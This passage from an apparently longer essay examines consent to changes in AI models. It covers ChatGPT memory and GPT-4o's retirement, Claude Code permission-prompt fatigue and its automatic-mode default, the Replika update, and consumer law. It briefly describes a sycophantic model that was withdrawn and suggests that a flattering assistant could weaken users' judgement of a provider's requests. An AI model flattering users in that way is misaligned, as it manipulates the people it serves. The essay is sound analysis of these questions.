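Perhaps only people with strong views opened an optional page. The 132 people who answered with staff present provide a rough check on this, because nobody in that group stayed silent. They said yes to 69.3% of the questions, compared with 65.8% for all choosers. If the silent portal users also resembled the choosers, about 9,200 of them would not have said yes to commercial use, so a broad agreement that included companies would have gone further than they wanted.

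Some people were much more cautious than average. In the couples who had contacted staff about data or samples, the 19 people who made choices said yes to only 26.3% of the questions, but they still took part in the project. Detailed choices may matter most to a small group like this. Similar users of an AI assistant might accept its memory but not everything the provider wants to do with it.

ChatGPT's settings page is like the optional page in the Australian portal. If the person in the running example never opened their settings after April 2025, OpenAI learned almost nothing about whether they wanted ChatGPT to draw on their old conversations. To find out, OpenAI would have had to ask where the person would see the question.

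### How often people change their minds

Few people in dynamic consent systems revise their answers. In the Australian study, 6.7% of the portal users who had made choices later changed at least one. They made 1,766 changes, and 60.6% of these came within an hour of the person's first answer, probably during the same visit. Haas and colleagues also cite the CHRIS study, a large dynamic consent project in which 22 of about 13,000 participants changed their choices between 2011 and 2018.

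Few people in the Australian study changed their answers later, and those changes clustered around particular events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. Another 43 people made 219 changes after everyone received an email warning that their answers would become final in 92 days. By contrast, news of a data breach at a telecommunications company had no visible effect, and only one person changed their answers in the week after news of a breach at a health insurer. People seem more likely to reconsider when something happens in their own dealings with a study, or when someone reminds them that they can.

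Participants in the Australian study also had little reason to revise their answers, because the questions stayed the same. But ChatGPT's memory became a different feature between 2024 and 2026, so the original answer of someone who never changed a setting in that time was applied to the new version.

People may be more likely to log on if they have already shown some interest. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* reports that 75% of the people who agreed to receive a link to another Australian system used it. That figure excludes everyone who did not want the link, and logging on is easier than making a decision.

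### What a default does to the answer

Defaults influence even people who open a settings page. In *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) studied 1,246 patients at two medical centers in California. The centers acted on the patients' choices for the length of the study. Some patients had to select the information they were willing to share, while others began with everything selected and had to deselect what they wanted to withhold. The form listed 18 broad categories for some patients and 59 separate items for others.

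Patients whose forms began with everything selected shared more, and the difference was statistically significant for all 59 items. It remained significant for 58 after adjusting for factors such as age and health literacy. The length of the form mattered much less, with significant differences for only 9 items after adjustment.

Most patients used the choices they had. An all-or-nothing question would have misrepresented the 72.9% who wanted to share some things and not others. Another 23.4% would share everything with every type of institution, and 3.7% would share nothing. Almost half (47.4%) refused to share anything with for-profit institutions, compared with 3.7% for the institution that treated them.

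These results also affect how a provider should interpret its own statistics. OpenAI based its new default for health records on what most users had already chosen. Now that the option is the default, its popularity would be weaker evidence of what users prefer, because the figure would include people who had left the setting alone.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

People who use agents to write software can face dozens of requests for permission in an afternoon, whereas biobank donors may go years without hearing from researchers. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes programs and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably safe.

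Anthropic had a research company run a test with 1,053 paid participants. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Of the participants, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after seeing 50 or more prompts.

Ploug and Holm's account of routinisation would predict this decline. But the testers did badly even at the start, when they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Showing them fewer prompts might have prevented the decline without making them careful.

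The test may exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers knew they were taking part in a study and were not using their own files, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in showing that people were poor at reviewing prompts, because it published the figures to justify a new default that would replace most of the prompts with an automated check.

Other researchers have found similar habits, though mostly by asking people about them. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point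 of being faster". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts.

People can also read a prompt and learn very little from it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user had approved a request that did not make its effects clear. For example, a request to run a setup script can look routine without showing what the script contains.

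Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. People who approve almost every command therefore don't approve everything. The difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since a plan may be more likely to need changes, and rejecting one can mean "do it another way", whereas rejecting a command usually means "don't do that". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests that users reject more plans partly because plans give them much more information than the single line of code in a typical permission prompt.

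People who stop approving each step may still be supervising the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt it more often. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely when an agent asked to change or delete something or gain greater control of the computer.

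### Anthropic's new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automatic mode the default for new Claude Code sessions for individual subscribers and small teams. It notified users who had never set a default and switched their new sessions automatically. Those who had chosen a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to change it. Nothing changed for people who had fixed their setting or whose team administrator had done so. In October, Anthropic announced that the automatic mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

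Anthropic was more careful with people who had expressed a preference than with others. But never having set a default is weak evidence of a preference, as the unopened pages in Australia show. Anthropic already had a one-time question that it could have asked everyone.

The company found that 62% of its users had either turned off the permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. It could reply that these users had shown what they wanted in other ways, and many of them would probably have welcomed the new mode. However, 22.4% of people in Salerno and colleagues' survey refused blanket permissions and preferred to answer each request. Salerno and colleagues also advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that the person is tired. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" to get back to work has not really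 made a decision about how an agent should behave in the future.

The 97% approval rate does not show that users agreed to lose the prompts. Making the automatic mode the default may still be justified if it prevents more harm than hurried clicking does, but that justification is based on safety and would apply equally to users who had never approved a prompt.

### Rules set in advance

Letting people decide beforehand when an agent should ask might reduce prompts without taking away their control. This approach is close to meta consent. Yan (2026) tested it in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with people who did not work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond those tasks, such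 as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

One group of 34 people had to approve every action. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, leaving most decisions until later.

When the assistant then asked about actions outside its tasks, the people who had set rules approved 66.8% of them, while those who had to decide on every action approved 40.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" for a category did not see requests in that category, which left the more permissive people to answer. But even counting those automatic refusals, 60% of the unnecessary actions the assistant attempted in the group with rules went ahead, so the difference remains.

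The reason is unclear from the experiment. Setting rules may have made people feel protected, so that later requests seemed already vetted. Wanting the assistant to ask did not make people more likely to refuse. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but Yan found no reliable difference in total time once the time spent setting the rules was included.

Yan's result suggests that a meta consent system could follow everyone's instructions about when to ask and still collect hasty approvals. Ploug and Holm's Danish test recorded when people wanted to be asked, but not how carefully they would have answered. "Never" rules are more dependable because they work even when the user is distracted. People in Yan's study chose "never" most often for private information, but in only 10 of 35 cases.

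### The number, timing and size of requests

The evidence on fatigue comes mainly from agents that ask many times in one session. Asking ChatGPT users about material changes would have been far less demanding, because only three of OpenAI's changes between April 2025 and May 2026 called for a new agreement. Three questions in 13 months are unlikely to wear anyone out by themselves. The fall in vigilance among Anthropic's testers is therefore a good reason not to ask users about every command, but it hardly justifies using their conversations in a new way without asking.

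People who are used to approving an agent's actions may approve requests about their data out of habit, so the assistant should not interrupt a task to ask about a material change. It could ask when the user starts a new session. It should not leave the question on an optional settings page, because most people may never see it.

A provider could also invite people to review their choices after an event that might have changed their minds. The Australian participants reconsidered after their test results and before a deadline. A user might reconsider after connecting an email account or seeing the first advertisement based on a memory. A short reminder then would probably be more useful than one on a fixed date, although a yearly report would still reach people who hadn't noticed anything.

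A permission request can cover too little or too much. Users can learn little from a single command about what an agent is trying to do, while "Always Allow" covers situations they have not considered. In the *Options, Not Clicks* study, a new design made it easier to grant permissions with limits, such as letting an agent email only people at one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design. In the same way, an agent booking a restaurant could ask once for permission to contact up to three restaurants and give them the user's name and telephone number, but no health information. The user would make one decision instead of six or seven, and the agent would have to ask again before telling anyone about a nut allergy.

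The same approach would suit changes to memory. Asking users about each new note would produce a stream of requests like Claude Code's. In April 2025, a single question about past conversations, with an option to exclude particular ones, would have been more manageable.

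## Whether a user can refuse a change

A well-timed question about past conversations protects users only if they can say no without losing too much. Consent has to be voluntary, and someone who would lose two years of memories or a tool they need for work may accept a change they dislike. How much a user would lose by refusing depends on the change. They may be able to switch off one feature or keep an older version, but they can refuse some changes only by giving up the assistant.

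### When pressure undermines consent

Consent can be voluntary even when the alternative is bad. A patient with appendicitis may die without surgery, but her consent is still valid because the surgeon did not cause the illness and is not using it to control her. Consent is usually invalid when someone threatens to make a person worse off for refusing.

"Accept this or lose your account" may or may not be a threat, depending on what the user was entitled to before. A new user who refuses is left where they started. Manson used this point to defend biobanks that ask for lasting permission. But an existing user who refuses loses something they already have and helped build. Even so, a company doesn't owe anyone its service forever, so ending the service is not always a threat.

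Whether a user can refuse a change depends largely on what the change is. OpenAI needs permission to use a person's old conversations to choose advertisements, because that uses their information, but retiring a model only means it stops supplying a product. A waiver theorist would probably say that OpenAI needed nobody's consent to retire GPT-4o, since no norm requires a company to keep selling a product, though it may have owed users notice and time to adjust.

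Pressure to accept a change is hardest to defend when users who refuse lose more than they have to. Someone who refuses all memory can't get answers based on memory, whatever the provider does. But Gemini users who refused training also lost their chat history. Google could have let them keep it, since it later separated the two settings.

### How the person in the running example could refuse

| Change | Way to refuse | Cost of refusing |
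|---|---|---|
| Use of all past conversations, April 2025 | Turn off chat history and keep saved memories | Less personal answers |
| Newer models replace GPT-4o | Until February 2026, pay for a subscription and select GPT-4o; after that, none in ChatGPT | The subscription, and later the model itself |
| Advertisements that can draw on memories, February 2026 | Turn off ad personalization | Little, though the current conversation can still influence the ads |
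| Use of connected email for personal answers, May 2026 | Disconnect Gmail | ChatGPT can no longer search the person's email either |
| Automatic memory with a summary, June 2026 | Return to the older list, where OpenAI offers it | Notes that go out of date |
| Sending email, using websites and running "dots", June to September 2026 | Don't connect the account or create the dot | Only the new feature |

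The person could have refused most of these changes and kept using ChatGPT. Kane (2026), in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, argues that a meaningful way to opt out of unregulated consumer apps is "virtually non-existent", which is too strong for ChatGPT. But the person first had to know about each change and find the setting, and OpenAI can withdraw an option later, as it did with GPT-4o.

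Users cannot turn off every use of their information. OpenAI says that even when a user turns off memory, it can still use limited context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

### Withdrawing consent afterwards

When a donor withdraws, a biobank stops using the sample in new studies, but the results of earlier ones remain. The Havasupai got their remaining samples back in 2010, but this could not undo the papers researchers had already published.

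A ChatGPT user can withdraw more completely in some ways. If they turn off the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. If they delete a saved memory, ChatGPT stops using it to personalize answers, but OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

Training on users' conversations is closer to the biobank case, since a user can refuse future training but cannot easily undo past training. Biobank donors can at least read the published studies, while users have no practical way to find out what a model learned from their conversations.

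Deleting data also doesn't help users who object to a new model. They need the old model back, as many users requested in August 2025.

### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, but not for people on the Free plan. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying subscribers had needed more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

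Even subscribers who selected GPT-4o did not always get it. According to Wu, OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would send some sensitive conversations to another model regardless of the user's selection. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. Someone who chose GPT-4o to talk about a divorce might have lost it just when the conversation became emotional.

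On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it until April 3, but only in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations moved to newer models.

OpenAI explained the timing by saying that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and it probably understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying users could choose it and they had to switch from the default.

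Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets them build OpenAI's models into their own software. But Wu reports that on February 17 OpenAI removed the API version that was kept in line with the model in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A user with the skill and money to switch to the API could therefore get an older GPT-4o, but not the one they had been using.

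*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% made claims about rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice.

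Lai suggests that taking away the choice helped turn private disappointment into a protest about rights. The evidence for this is weak, since only 31 posts used such strong language and all the posts came from 381 accounts. People who write that a company "forced" something on them may already have been thinking in terms of rights. Still, the posts show that some users objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to GPT-5 itself.

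### Replika users after an update

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion for friendship or romance. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning them, and companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject".

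*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of all posts) to 63 (0.65%), and mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321. Unhappy users are more likely to post, so these figures don't measure how the average user felt, but they do show that an update can seriously distress some people.

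In March 2023 the company let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this remedy in an experiment with 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold averaged 51 on a 100-point scale of mourning if they could not go back, and 39 if they could. Those who imagined no change but also had the option to go back averaged 16.

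Keeping an old version available therefore seems to reduce the harm without removing it. In another experiment, with 302 users, even an update that only improved the companion's language skills raised average mourning from 14 to 21. The updates in both experiments were imaginary, and people may care less about an assistant they use for recipes and tax questions. But Lai's posts show that some people also grew attached to ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not sell as a companion.

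### Why leaving gets harder

Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify those with enough content. Only 2.3% of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Lai thinks leaving seemed impossible to many protesters, partly because ChatGPT was central to their work and partly because they thought their companion could exist only there. One user who had named the assistant wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." However, people who had happily moved to another assistant had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag for saving GPT-4o.

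Stored memory is one reason to stay with an assistant, because a new one has no record of the user's job, family or nut allergy. Habit is another reason. Lai describes people who had learned GPT-4o's quirks, developed ways of prompting it and built their work around its answers. That effort loses much of its value with a different model, even one from the same company.

The effort of switching limits what we can infer from people staying. Suppose that moving to another assistant would take someone ten hours, and a change is as bad for them as losing six. They will probably stay, even though they would have refused the change if they could. Their continued use shows only that leaving seemed worse. An assistant that remembers more about its users is harder to replace, so its provider can make more harmful changes before they leave.

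Companies that want new customers have a reason to make switching easier. On March 26, 2026, Google introduced a tool for moving memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers about them. The user then pastes that summary into Gemini.

The tool could save users much of the work of explaining their lives again, and they can read the summary before handing it over. But Gaertner objects that the old assistant, not a person, assembled the summary from passing remarks. If ChatGPT had wrongly recorded a cough as persistent, Gemini would receive the mistake without the conversation that might correct it. The old assistant may also leave things out. Pasting the summary into Gemini doesn't delete anything from ChatGPT, so if users forget to delete their old data, two companies will hold it.

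The tool also cannot transfer the old model's manner or the user's skill in working with it. It does the most to make leaving easier for people who mainly want an assistant to know a few facts about them, and the least for those who protested in August 2025.

In The Regulatory Review's *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a "Right to Leave" that would let people transfer or erase their information without undue burden. This right would require the old provider to cooperate, whereas Google's tool relies on whatever the old assistant will write. But it would not help a user if every other assistant has changed in the same way.

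### Whether an assistant can weaken later consent

An assistant might also influence how its user judges a change. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

This does not show that GPT-4o persuaded anyone to defend it. People also campaign to save pubs and television programs, and nobody concludes that they have lost their judgement. It would also be too convenient for a company to encourage attachment to a product and then dismiss users' objections as a symptom of it.

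Attachment may matter more for changes that the provider wants users to accept. Someone who can't bear to lose an assistant will fight the removal of its model, but may agree to almost any new use of their data to keep it, even if the assistant never argues for the change. A flattering model, like the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, could also make its user less critical of the company's requests.

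The studies of GPT-4o and Replika measured how people reacted to losing something, so they don't test either possibility. Researchers could test whether an assistant affects people's decisions about consent by giving them either a flattering or a neutral version for a month, then asking everyone, in the same words and outside the assistant, whether it may use its memories of them for advertising. If users of the flattering version agreed more often, providers would have good reason to distrust consent from people who use such a model.

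### What the law requires

European Union law already gives consumers some protection when a digital service changes. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive, has applied since January 1, 2022. It covers services that a company supplies over a period of time. The company may make a change that it doesn't need to make to keep the service in line with the contract and the law, but only under these conditions:

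- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company tells the consumer about the change clearly.

If the change causes more than minor harm to the consumer's access to or use of the service, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer does not have this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

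If a subscriber in France depended on GPT-4o, a court would have to decide whether losing it was more than a minor harm, given that ChatGPT could still answer the same questions. If it was, the subscriber could leave without paying a penalty, but could not make OpenAI keep the model. That is a weak remedy for someone whose main problem is that leaving is too hard. The right to leave may also do little about advertisements based on memories, which might not make the service any harder to use. The GDPR's limits on personal data are more relevant to those advertisements.

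In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has focused on data. Its blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), published on February 13, warned companies against quietly changing their terms. Its main point, quoted in Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), was that it may be unfair or deceptive to adopt "more permissive data practices" and tell consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. The FTC's examples were sharing data with third parties and using it to train AI. It cited a case from two decades earlier in which it accused Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, of changing its privacy policy to share customers' data without notifying them or getting their consent.

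The post applied an existing ban on unfair and deceptive practices rather than creating a new rule, so companies would still have to obey the ban if the FTC withdrew the post. The warning came too late, according to VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*. It only partly fits ChatGPT's changes. OpenAI's use of old conversations in April 2025 was retroactive, but OpenAI gave users an in-app notice, so the change was hardly surreptitious. The post also did not address companies replacing a model.

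The European Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on November 11, 2026. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve it, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes a package that would replace one consumer directive and amend two others. The Digital Content Directive is not among them, so its Article 19 would continue to apply.

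Several of its provisions would affect assistants. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and would bar companies from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data such as health information. That could stop a provider from using an assistant's memory of a user's illness to choose an advertisement, even if the user had accepted terms that allowed it. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for some violations.

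Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the draft also counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". European law already judges misleading practices partly by whether they lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made. A misleading notice that kept someone using an assistant could therefore break the rules even if they bought nothing. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

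*EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another rule that would require companies to remind customers and get their active acceptance before a free trial becomes a paid contract. A similar rule for material changes to an assistant would have required OpenAI to get users' active acceptance before using their old conversations.

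### Changes that providers cannot make optional

Providers have good reasons to refuse some requests to keep an earlier version. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, it could not responsibly have left it running for users who enjoyed the flattery. A security fix may also protect other people, for example by preventing an agent from sending a user's private messages to strangers. The Digital Content Directive allows for this by leaving necessary updates outside Article 19. *Modifications on the digital content or digital service by the trader* (2021) likewise separates updates that a company has to supply from changes it chooses to make.

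The safety argument covers only the part of a change that makes the assistant safer. If a provider combines a security fix with a new use of memories, users should be able to accept the fix and refuse the rest. OpenAI's practice of switching models during sensitive conversations is harder to judge, because it might protect a person in crisis but also overrides the choice of someone who only wants to talk about a divorce. OpenAI could have told users each time it switched and let them object when it had misread the situation.

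Old models also cost money to run and maintain. OpenAI said that retiring models allowed it to focus on improving the ones most people use. A company with limited staff and computers can reasonably decline to support every old model, and some users would be paying for others' preferences if it did. But it can still offer a transition period. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, enterprise and education customers can keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt their work. Subscribers who had built their work around GPT-4o had known since August 2025 that OpenAI might remove it, but OpenAI gave them 15 days' notice of the final date.
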